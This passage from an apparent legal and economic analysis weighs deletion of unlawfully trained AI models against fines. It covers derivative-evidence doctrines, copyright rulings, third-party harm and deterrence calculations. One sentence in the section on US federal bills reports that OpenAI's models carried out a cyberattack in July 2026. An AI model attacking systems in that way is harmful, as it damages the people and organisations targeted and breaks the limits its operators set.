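### Limits on derivative evidence

American courts recognise three limits on excluding derivative evidence. Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on model deletion when he published in 2025, so applying these limits to models means reasoning by analogy.

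The first limit is the independent source doctrine. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents broke into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana and left. They then obtained a warrant without telling the judge about the break-in. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the agents would have applied for the warrant anyway and what they saw had not influenced the judge's decision to issue it.

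For a model, an independent source would be a lawful copy of the same data. A developer that trained on licensed textbooks could keep its model even if it had also downloaded pirated copies. A developer that could have bought a licence but didn't should lose the argument, just as police do when they could have asked for a warrant but didn't. The case is harder when a developer trains on pirated books, sees how much they help, and then buys a licence and retrains. Under *Murray*, that purchase would not be independent, because the violation prompted it.

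The second limit is inevitable discovery. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), an Iowa detective improperly persuaded a murder suspect to lead police to a girl's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area. The Court admitted evidence about the body because prosecutors had shown that the volunteers would probably have found it anyway.

A developer could make the same kind of argument by showing that its model would have been as good without the unlawful data. As in *Nix*, the party that broke the law should bear the burden of proof. The developer of a small model can retrain it without the disputed data and compare the two versions. Training the largest language models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so their developers would have to experiment on smaller models and persuade a court that the results also apply to the larger ones. Lee criticises existing deletion orders because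 they don't allow this argument. They treat the developer as if it would otherwise have built no model, even where it would plainly have built nearly the same one.

The third limit, attenuation, applies when the link between the violation and the evidence has become too weak. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), agents arrested a man unlawfully and released him. Several days later he came back voluntarily and made a statement, which the Court admitted. Judges now weigh how much time passed, what happened in between and how flagrant the misconduct was.

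Attenuation could protect a later model trained on the first one's outputs, because the later model never processes the unlawful data directly. Developers often train models this way, a technique called distillation. But the FTC's usual wording, which covers anything derived "in whole or in part" from the data, is probably broad enough to include the later model.

A third party whose much larger training dataset included some of the old model's answers, collected from public websites, would have a good claim to attenuation. A developer that distilled its model the week before deleting it would have none, because the new model would preserve what the developer gained from the violation. Elapsed time is a poor guide, since distillation can be quick. A court would learn more from what else went into the new model and why the developer built it.

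### "No bad bytes"

The FTC's orders contain none of these limits. Wilf-Townsend calls their approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deletion of the whole model.

He uses Shakespeare to illustrate the problem. The complete works contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens (the words or parts of words in which developers measure text). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the training data. If using the plays had been unlawful, OpenAI would still have had to delete GPT-4 under the FTC's wording, even though most of the model's customers want help with things like software and translation.

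Ordinary disgorgement takes only the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant normally has to offer evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that profit.

Wilf-Townsend also worries that a private claimant whose 500-word blog post was in the training data could threaten a company with the loss of its main product and settle for far more than the post was worth. A public agency might decide not to press such a claim, but a private claimant has little reason not to.

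He does not think the FTC's early orders were excessive. Cambridge Analytica gathered its Facebook data to build the models it was ordered to delete. Everalbum had combined its users' photos with public datasets, but competitors could use those datasets too, so the photos probably supplied much of its models' commercial value.

In place of the FTC's rule, Wilf-Townsend proposes that a court consider four matters:

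1. **Share of value.** The court roughly estimates what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate.
2. **Culpability.** If the share is small, deletion may still be justified against a developer that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A developer that reasonably relied on a supplier's assurances has a stronger case for keeping its model.
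3. **Balance of hardships.** The court compares the harm that deletion would do to the developer with the harm that the model's survival would do to the claimant. It also considers the public, including businesses and patients who depend on the model.
4. **Alternatives.** The court asks whether a narrower order would work. It could require filters on the model's outputs, further training, or a fee each time the model reproduces protected material. It could also order the developer to remove only the unlawful data's influence, if that is technically possible.

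The third step comes from disputes over land. When someone builds a few inches over a boundary, the usual remedy is to remove the structure. But courts often let it stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder did not know about the mistake. A developer that unknowingly included a few unlawful documents in a huge dataset could make a similar argument. The argument would fail if the model kept revealing a person's medical history and nobody could prevent it.

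A claimant who wins a deletion order in a private lawsuit can accept payment not to enforce it, so a developer who values the model more than the claimant values its destruction can pay to keep it. A regulator can hardly accept money for letting a company keep an unlawful model. Wilf-Townsend therefore thinks public agencies should be especially careful before destroying something valuable.

The test's weak point is deciding whose data to count. One novelist's books may have added almost nothing to a language model, while all novels together may have added a great deal. If each author sues alone, each author's share is trivial and the developer keeps a model built largely on unlawful copies. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges the problem and suggests that authors sue together.

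### Putting a value on the unlawful share

Margot Kaminski replies in Jotwell that valuing the data's contribution could undo some of the central benefits of deletion. Deletion, like exclusion, spares a court from putting a price on lost privacy. Wilf-Townsend's test would require a court to value both the model and the data's contribution to it.

Wilf-Townsend expects rough estimates to be good enough. Nobody can say exactly how much of GPT-4's value would come from John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules*, but it is clearly not a significant fraction.

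In a hypothetical example, one developer has a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% of them unlawful, and another has a face recognition model trained on 5 million photographs, 60% of them unlawful. A rough first estimate can start from the assumption that every token or photograph contributed equally to its model's value.

| | Large language model | Small face recognition model |
|---|---|---|
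| Unlawful data | 10 billion tokens (0.1%) | 3 million photographs (60%) |
| Value of the model | $2 billion | $5 million |
| Value from the unlawful data | $2 million | $3 million |
| Loss from deletion, compared with that gain | 1,000 times | 1.7 times |

The two developers gained similar amounts from breaking the law, but a "no bad bytes" rule would cost one of them $2 billion and the other $5 million. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, the small model should probably be deleted, but the large one should be kept unless its developer acted knowingly or the model is still doing serious harm.

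Assuming equal contributions is crude, though. Ten billion tokens would fill about 75,000 books of 100,000 words each. If the language model learned to handle long documents from those books, and customers pay for that ability, the unlawful share might be 5% of the value, or $100 million. Deletion would still cost 20 times the gain.

It might for the small model. Accuracy usually improves less with each additional photograph, so a model trained on only the 2 million lawful ones might be worth $4.5 million. The unlawful photographs would then have added $500,000, and deletion would cost the developer ten times that gain. The regulator would prefer the first calculation and the developer the second. Wilf-Townsend asks how much of the value is "derived from" the unlawful data, and either calculation could answer that.

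Researchers have developed ways to divide credit for a model's performance among the batches of data used to train it. One uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, and averages how much a batch improves the model when added to every possible combination of the other batches. With 20 batches there are more than a million combinations, and an exact calculation would require training a model on each, so in practice researchers approximate the value.

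The volume of data is an especially poor guide when a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Lee mentions CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters describes as based on GPT-4 and fine-tuned with more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions were a tiny part of all the training data but probably supplied most of what lawyers pay for. Lee thinks deletion might be the right remedy if someone had collected them illegally.

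Kaminski's objection is therefore strong for fine-tuned and medium-sized models, and weak where the unlawful share is obviously tiny or obviously dominant. Courts could reduce the difficulty by presuming that the model's value came from the unlawful data unless the developer proved otherwise. They use a similar presumption when they calculate disgorged profits. The developer has the training records and can run the experiments, so it is better placed than a regulator to value the data's contribution.

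### Copyright and the contents of a model

These ideas are especially hard to apply to copyright, because one language model may be trained on works belonging to hundreds of thousands of owners. Wilf-Townsend thinks section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, which lets courts order the destruction of printing plates and other copying equipment, plausibly covers a model if users can get it to reproduce a protected text almost word for word.

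Even then, the judge would have a choice. Courts apply the usual test for a permanent injunction, considering whether the owner has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires.

In the best-known American settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated books but kept its models. Authors had sued the company, which develops the Claude models, for copying their books (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) puts the library at more than 7 million books and the settlement at $1.5 billion. That came to about $3,000 for each of the roughly 480,000 books covered.

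Alsup treated the piracy separately from the training, which he found lawful, so the authors had little basis for asking him to destroy the model. The settlement was still expensive, since $3,000 per book is many times what a book costs.

A narrower system might have fared worse under Wilf-Townsend's test. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on memos that a contractor's lawyers had written using Westlaw's summaries of court rulings. The tool competed with Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, so the summaries may have accounted for much of its value. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters won again on appeal in September. Ross had stopped operating in 2021, so a deletion order would have achieved little.

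European courts have had to decide whether a model is a copy. If it is, a copyright owner can ask a court to stop its distribution without tracing any profits. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

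In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stability's model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had never contained or stored the photographs (Adde, 2026). The judge accepted that an electronic file could be an infringing copy. But it was not enough that Stability's developers had copied photographs while making the model, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

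A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite result about song lyrics. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court held that a model reproduces a work when it memorises the work, and again when it delivers the text to a user. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court applied that exception only to the preparation of training data. The law firm CMS reports that the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across the model's parameters.

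The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence differed. The London judge found no photographs in Stable Diffusion, while the Munich judges found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. A British court could accept the reasoning in *Getty* and still treat a model that had memorised a photograph as an infringing copy.

The Munich approach could bring back the "no bad bytes" problem. The lyrics of a few songs are a negligible part of a large model, but the court ordered OpenAI not to store them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. If OpenAI cannot remove the lyrics, it may be unable to keep the model in Germany.

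The court acknowledged that removing training data from a model is difficult but left the developer to find a solution. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences or retraining. A filter would stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics without removing them from the model. A licence would cover both the printed lyrics and those in the model, which gives GEMA the kind of bargaining power that worries Wilf-Townsend.

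OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, expects that the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2026 the Munich court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour, in its case against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno may not copy certain songs or use them for training without permission, and must disclose information about its profits. That ruling is not final either.

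The London judge who let Getty appeal said the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even a win for Getty might have limited reach. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK. The website version runs on servers abroad, so Stability could presumably keep offering it.

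The EU's Court of Justice may soon address liability for what AI models produce. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. Such liability would encourage developers to control their models' outputs, regardless of what the models contain.

### Customers and other third parties

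Even a proportionate order can harm people who had nothing to do with the violation. Lee describes a shop's security camera that relies on several companies. One company's model detects faces in the video, another's compares them with a database, and a third company's system alerts the staff. If a court ordered the first company to delete its model, every other shop that used it would lose the service too.

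The damage would be greater with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt. Lee imagines a language model that powers both a hiring tool that discriminates against women and an email summariser that works well. Destroying the model because of the hiring tool would also shut down the summariser. Product recalls are usually more selective. When Takata's airbags began to rupture, manufacturers recalled only the car models linked to the fault.

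Disgorgement law normally protects innocent people who benefit from someone else's wrong. They may have to give something back, but only under the measure that yields the smallest liability. A hospital that built a diagnostic system on a foundation model would be an innocent beneficiary if the developer had trained the model on unlawful data. Yet the hospital could lose its whole system if the model had to be deleted.

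An order to delete a model can leave the wrongdoer with no loss. A data broker might collect photographs illegally and sell them to a developer with an assurance that they are lawful. If a regulator then orders the deletion of the model trained on them, the developer loses its investment and the broker keeps the money. Following the data to the model therefore penalizes the developer, although the broker is the one to deter.

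Lee makes a similar argument about Rite Aid. The company did not develop models, so she concludes that it lost nothing when it was ordered to delete derived ones. Deletion also did not change where Rite Aid had put its cameras. She argues that even perfectly accurate software would have subjected shoppers in non-white areas to more surveillance.

Her critique is a good reason to check whom an order will harm, but some customers can protect themselves. A large company can demand proof of where a model's training data came from, insist on compensation if a regulator has the model deleted, and keep a second supplier ready. The risk of losing a model would then put commercial pressure on developers to obey the law. A small clinic has much less bargaining power, but a court could help it by delaying deletion until customers have had time to switch.

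Delay would not help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama. An order to delete it would bind Meta but not the people who hold the millions of other copies. That would give the claimant little protection, which is an argument against making the order. But if courts refused for that reason, a developer could protect an unlawful model from deletion by releasing its weights.

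## Voiding compared with fines

A regulator that finds deletion pointless or excessive can fine the company instead. Which sanction deters better depends on more than its cost, because a deployer deciding whether to pay for an honest assessment will also consider how likely each sanction is and how much it could gain by evading.

### Expected loss

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the model that economists still use. The essay, which first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying it. If an offence brings in income Y, and the offender faces a punishment worth f with probability p, the offender's expected utility is:

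pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

U is utility, the satisfaction that a given income brings. For a large company that cares only about its average profit, the formula reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected loss, or the size of the sanction multiplied by its probability.

Applying the model to an AI deployment takes four figures:

- V, the profit that the deployment would still earn if nobody interfered;
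- c, the cost of an honest assessment;
- p, the probability that a regulator or court imposes the sanction;
- F, the fine.

Suppose an insurer wants to price health policies with an AI system worth €500 million in future profit. An honest assessment costs €2 million, and the chance of a sanction for skipping it is 5%. If the sanction is voiding, the expected loss from skipping is €25 million, so the insurer should pay for the assessment. With a €15 million fine instead, the expected loss is only €0.75 million, and skipping is cheaper.

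A fine above €40 million would also change the insurer's decision, as would enough inspections to raise the chance of a €15 million fine above 13.3%. At any given probability, voiding carries a larger expected loss than a fine whenever V is larger than F.

Risk aversion can widen the gap. A founder whose entire €500 million fortune depends on one model may be willing to pay more than the expected loss of €25 million to avoid a 5% chance of losing everything. If her utility rises with the square root of her wealth, she would pay up to €48.75 million.

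In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to the size of a punishment, and people who like risk respond more to its probability. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that most offenders liked risk. If company managers resembled these offenders, extra inspections would work better than harsher sanctions, but there is little reason to expect an insurer's board to share their attitude to risk.

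### When an honest assessment would stop the deployment

Complying costs the insurer in the example only €2 million, because its system would pass. An assessment could instead reveal a fault that is expensive or impossible to repair.

| Result of an honest assessment | Cost of complying | Expected loss from voiding | Expected loss from a €15m fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system passes | €2m | €25m | €0.75m |
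| The system needs a €10m repair | €12m | €25m | €0.75m |
| The insurer must abandon the system | €502m | €25m | €0.75m |

If the insurer would have to abandon the system, it gains about €500 million by evading, and neither sanction deters it. A fine would have to reach about €10 billion to deter it, because the insurer has only a 5% chance of paying. Voiding could not deter the insurer even if the regulator caught every evader, because it would take away profits that the insurer would also have lost by being honest.

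A deployer usually doesn't know in advance how an assessment will turn out. Let q be the chance that it would end the deployment. An honest insurer keeps V with probability 1 − q and pays c, while an evader keeps V with probability 1 − p. Honesty pays when:

(p − q)V > c

With the figures above, q must be below 4.6%. Voiding therefore encourages an honest assessment only if the insurer thinks it is more likely to be caught than to fail, so voiding gives the weakest incentive to deployers with serious doubts about their systems.

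This calculation uses the same p for good and bad systems. A system that overcharges thousands of people will attract complaints, so its chance of a sanction might be 40%. The expected loss from voiding would then be €200 million, which is still much less than €500 million.

### Gain and harm

The €10 billion fine would remove the whole gain from evasion. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) instead sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the expected fine equals the harm. If the insurer's system would do €100 million of harm, the fine would be €2 billion. The insurer would still deploy the system, and on this theory it should, because the profit exceeds the harm.

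That conclusion is hard to accept if the conduct violates fundamental rights. A legislature may decide that profit from such a violation should not count as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell recognise that excluding the offender's gain would justify stronger deterrence, possibly enough to prevent the conduct entirely.

Fines can at least be larger for more harmful violations. The loss from voiding depends on what the system is worth to its owner, which may have little to do with the harm. Suppose a landlord's tenant-screening software will save it €3 million but wrongly rejects thousands of families. The expected loss from voiding is €150,000, too little to justify even a modest assessment. Voiding a more valuable system over the same missing document could cost its owner €500 million, even if the system harmed nobody.

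Fines have often been smaller than the harm done. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm the corporations had caused. The estimate leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the corporations paid more in total.

### Profits, replacements and rebuilds

Deletion does not take back profits a company has already earned. Suppose the insurer's €500 million comes in evenly over five years. If a regulator orders deletion after three years, the insurer loses €200 million and keeps €300 million. With a 5% chance of such an order, the expected loss is €10 million, which still exceeds the cost of assessment. If the insurer expects any order to arrive in the last five months, the expected loss is too small to justify the assessment.

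A fine need not shrink as the system's remaining life gets shorter. Annulment can also recover past gains if it comes with refunds, as it did for Robodebt's debts. A deletion order would need a separate order to recover profits, and the FTC has been unable to obtain one under Section 13(b) since *AMG*.

The timing is worse for models that companies replace often. If a developer releases a new model every year and an investigation takes two years, the order will destroy a model that nobody uses, much as Clarifai deleted models trained on photographs it had received twelve years earlier. The developer loses more if the order also covers successors built from the old model.

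A company that can rebuild loses only the cost of rebuilding plus the profit it misses in the meantime, not the whole of V. If the insurer could train a lawful replacement for €20 million in two months, deletion would cost it about €37 million. The expected loss would be about €1.8 million, just below the cost of the assessment, so the insurer would skip it.

The cost of rebuilding after a deletion order depends partly on preparation. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told CyberScoop that AI systems are not designed to be rolled back, and that undoing what a model has learned might require retraining. The law firm Locke Lord recommends that companies keep several versions of their databases, some without the riskier data. Following this advice gives a company better records and also leaves it with less to fear from a deletion order.

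Locke Lord adds that companies will need impact assessments to guide their AI strategy. This is modest evidence that the threat of deletion leads lawyers to recommend assessments, though the firm notes that other data processing also requires them.

If the only violation was a missing assessment, the insurer could complete it and switch the system back on without rebuilding anything. If that took three months, the insurer would lose €25 million in profit and still pay €2 million for the assessment. The expected loss is €1.35 million, which is less than the €2 million it would save by skipping the assessment, so a threat to suspend the system until it is assessed is not enough. Voiding is a stronger deterrent when it takes away something that a late assessment cannot restore, such as premiums the insurer has already collected.

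### How often regulators impose severe sanctions

The comparison so far has assumed that both sanctions have the same 5% probability. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if punishments are very high, and American judges have been similarly reluctant to exclude evidence against people who are plainly guilty. Polinsky and Shavell add that high sanctions may lead offenders to work harder to avoid detection.

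Voiding can carry a larger expected loss than a fine even if regulators impose it much less often. If V is €500 million and F is €15 million, voiding needs to be only slightly more than 3% as likely as a fine. But its expected loss must also exceed the €2 million cost of assessment, which requires a probability above 0.4%. The FTC obtained only about ten deletion orders between 2019 and early 2025. Nobody knows how many companies trained models on unlawful data in those years, but if there were 5,000, the chance of an order was 0.2%, half of that threshold.

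Court mistakes also weaken the incentive. If a court has probability e of voiding the results of an honest assessment because it misjudges the document's quality, assessing honestly reduces the risk of voiding by only p − e. At e = 2%, this still saves the insurer €15 million in expected losses. But if the legal standard is so vague that honest and careless deployers face nearly the same risk, a good assessment is hardly worth paying for, however severe the sanction.

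Clear standards have another advantage. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the law punishes only people who fall below a standard, and everyone meets it, nobody is punished. A credible threat of deletion might therefore protect people even if no model is ever deleted.

### Deployers that cannot pay

Polinsky and Shavell show that if the ideal fine is larger than an offender's wealth, the law will deter too little, because the offender can't pay the excess.

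Suppose a start-up has €3 million in assets and a model expected to earn €60 million. If the chance of being penalized is 5%, a €15 million fine carries an expected loss of only €150,000, because the start-up can pay at most €3 million. Deleting the model carries an expected loss of €3 million, enough to justify spending €2 million on an assessment. The start-up might sell the model to pay the fine, which would narrow the difference, but buyers may pay little for a product that depends on its founders.

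Voiding is therefore useful against a company with little money but good prospects, and much less useful against one with neither. Cambridge Analytica, for example, had already shut down when the FTC ordered it to destroy its algorithms. If a failed company's model still has a buyer, deletion prevents the buyer from using it, but creditors bear most of the loss, and the managers who skipped the assessment may have left.

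Polinsky and Shavell explain imprisonment for ordinary crime partly by the fact that most offenders have few assets. The nearest equivalent for companies would be to make managers personally liable.

### Fine ceilings

The €15 million in the example comes from the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives the Act's highest maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This applies to practices that Article 5 prohibits. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent.

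According to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover for other high-risk breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving incorrect or misleading information. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000 for a breach in the 3% tier.

The 3% tier may not apply to a missing fundamental rights assessment. The Act's original wording lists deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the Article 27 duty to carry out this assessment, so the fine depends on each country's rules. Article 99 also lets countries adopt non-monetary measures, which could include a voiding remedy.

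The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. These breaches include giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate. The fine must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

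American state laws set much lower maximum fines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets California's maximum at $1 million per violation. From 1 January 2027, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states only the attorney general can seek these penalties, which makes them less likely.

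| Law and violation | Maximum at €1bn or $1bn turnover | Maximum at €50bn or $50bn turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices | €70m | €3.5bn |
| AI Act, 3% tier | €30m | €1.5bn |
| AI Act, incorrect information | €10m | €500m |
| SB 53, per violation | $1m | $1m |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | $1m |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3m | $3m |

Both states lowered their penalties to these amounts. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records a cut from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a tenfold cut in New York, where the maximums had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. According to the firm, both laws now define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is therefore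 less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Neither penalty clause provides for deletion. Both penalize a developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. The US Supreme Court raised the same concern in *Caceres* about agencies that write their own rules. New York may be able to limit how far developers can do this, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

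A fine based on turnover can exceed the €500 million loss of a model if the company's turnover is above €16.7 billion for a 3% fine, or €7.1 billion for a 7% fine. A company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined €3 billion at the 3% rate, as much as losing six such models. Deterring an insurer whose system would fail its assessment would take a €10 billion fine, which is within the 7% ceiling for a company with turnover above €143 billion. However, regulators would have to impose the maximum, and companies would have to expect it.

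### Penalties and blocking in the US federal bills

Congress has not passed a law that sets penalties for developers of the most advanced models, but members made several proposals in 2026. Published accounts of these proposals describe fines and powers to block a model rather than orders to delete one.

The Great American AI Act, drafted in June, would require outside audits and set civil penalties (DLA Piper, *US Federal*). In July, after OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack, House members proposed a stronger bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same month, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

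*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three main proposals as of December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

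Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would combine civil penalties for violations with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement mentions no power to destroy a model.

Blocking leaves the developer with the model, which it can repair and submit again. The developer loses only the profit from the months of delay, unless the regulator never gives permission. For a developer expecting €100 million a year in profit, a three-month delay costs €25 million, far less than losing a €500 million model.

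Even so, requiring approval before release can deter better than deletion afterward. A developer that skips the evaluation cannot lawfully release the model at all, so it doesn't have a 95% chance of keeping the profits. An open release without approval would also be easy to detect. Requiring approval therefore addresses the two main weaknesses of deletion, which are the low chance of an order and the profits earned before it. A developer could still submit a misleading evaluation, and it could use an unreleased model internally unless the law also covered internal use.

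Federal law could also remove the state penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models but overridden state AI laws. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

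### Combining fines with voiding

Fines and voiding can together give a company enough reason to comply when neither would alone. The insurer that could rebuild for about €37 million faced an expected loss of about €1.8 million from deletion and €0.75 million from the fine, for a total of about €2.6 million, which is more than the €2 million assessment. If the regulator only suspends the system for three months, adding the fine raises the expected loss from €1.35 million to €2.1 million, which is also more than the assessment.

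Combining voiding with fines adds little if an honest assessment would have ended the deployment. Voiding reduces the fine needed to deter the insurer from about €10 billion to about €9.5 billion.

A fine can also make voiding enforceable. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. Without a further penalty, a company could ignore an order to withdraw a profitable model without losing anything.

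Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should use fines as far as possible before turning to a more costly sanction, such as prison. If the fine is below its maximum, the state can raise it and shorten the prison sentence, which saves money without changing deterrence. Becker explains that this is because a fine moves money from the offender to everyone else, while prison leaves both worse off.

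Deleting a useful model is like imprisonment in that the owner and its customers lose something and nobody receives it. A regulator should therefore normally start with a fine and order deletion only if the largest fine it can collect is too small. Starting with a fine makes less sense if the model is still doing harm, since the harm would continue. The argument also doesn't apply to annulling a welfare debt, which costs society little more than a fine does and returns the money to the person who paid it.

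For a large technology company with many products, a fine based on turnover is usually the stronger threat. It can exceed the value of any one model, and the company can't avoid it by replacing that model. Voiding is the stronger threat to a start-up or medium-sized company that depends on one valuable system, particularly one it would struggle to rebuild.

A company that rents its AI system from a supplier has little to lose from the system's deletion, because it can switch to another product. A fine would affect it more, and so would annulling the decisions it made with the system if those decisions brought in money. Annulment is a stronger remedy than a fine against a public agency that collects debts, because fining an agency, where national law allows it, mostly moves money from one public account to another. Neither remedy has much effect on a police force that rarely needs its face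 matches in court. Requiring the force to get approval before each use would affect it more, if somebody checks that it does so.

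## Whether voiding makes assessments more honest

A deployer can respond to the threat of a severe sanction by producing an assessment that isn't honest. Whether deployers tell the truth depends on what happens to those that admit a fault compared with those that hide one.

### Three ways an assessment fails

A deployer may have no assessment, as when Rite Aid used facial recognition for years without testing it. It may have a careless one, like the Essex Police assessment that relied on tests of another company's product. Or it may know about a defect and leave it out, as Australian officials left the legal warning about Robodebt out of their cabinet proposal.

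A court usually needs an expert to recognise a careless assessment, and a witness or internal documents to prove that someone hid a defect. If the law voids results only when the paperwork is missing, a deployer can keep its results by copying a form, without learning anything about its system.

The insurer in the earlier example has a pricing system that will earn €500 million over five years. The system overcharges older customers without the insurer's knowledge, and repairing it would cost €10 million. A proper test would cost €2 million and reveal the fault, whereas copying a form would cost almost nothing. Wherever the rule allows voiding, the insurer's expected loss is again €25 million, or 5% of €500 million.

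| What the insurer does | Expected cost if only a missing assessment leads to voiding | Expected cost if a missing test or a hidden fault leads to voiding |
|---|---|---|
| Writes no assessment | €25m | €25m |
| Copies a form without testing | about €0 | €25m |
| Tests and hides the fault | €2m | €27m |
| Tests, reports the fault and repairs it | €12m | €12m |

If only missing paperwork leads to voiding, submitting a copied form is the cheapest choice, and an honest assessment costs €12 million more. The broader rule makes an honest assessment the cheapest choice, but only under certain conditions.

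Voiding makes assessments more honest only if hidden faults come to light often enough. Hiding a fault saves the insurer the €10 million repair, so concealment pays whenever the chance of losing the system is below 2%. The chance could well be that low if only a few engineers know about the fault.

Admitting a fault also must not trigger the sanction. Suppose a customer's lawyer can quote the insurer's frank description of the problem, and this creates a 4% chance that a court voids the system even after the repair. Honesty would then cost the insurer €32 million, more than any other choice in the table.

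Finally, skipping the test has to be about as risky for the insurer as hiding the result. If only concealment led to voiding, the insurer could copy a form instead of testing and never find out that it was overcharging anyone.

AI law is too new to show how deployers behave under such rules. But American regulators and courts have long voided vehicle certificates, patents and building approvals because of statements or omissions in an application or report.

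### Vehicle emissions certificates

Every vehicle or engine made in or imported into the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, the manufacturer or importer describes the emission controls and submits test data. As with an AI assessment, the regulator relies on information from the company that wants approval.

EPA's *Actions to Void Certificates for Vehicle and Engines* gives eight grounds for voiding a certificate, including false or incomplete information, inaccurate test data and missing records. The page lists about 170 voided certificates, nearly all for motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles from model years 2006 to 2012. EPA voided many of them after an investigation of two consultancies that helped companies get certified.

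Under its testing rules, the EPA treats information that a company submits through a consultant or anyone else as the company's own submission. A similar rule for AI would stop a police force from blaming its supplier for an invented accuracy figure.

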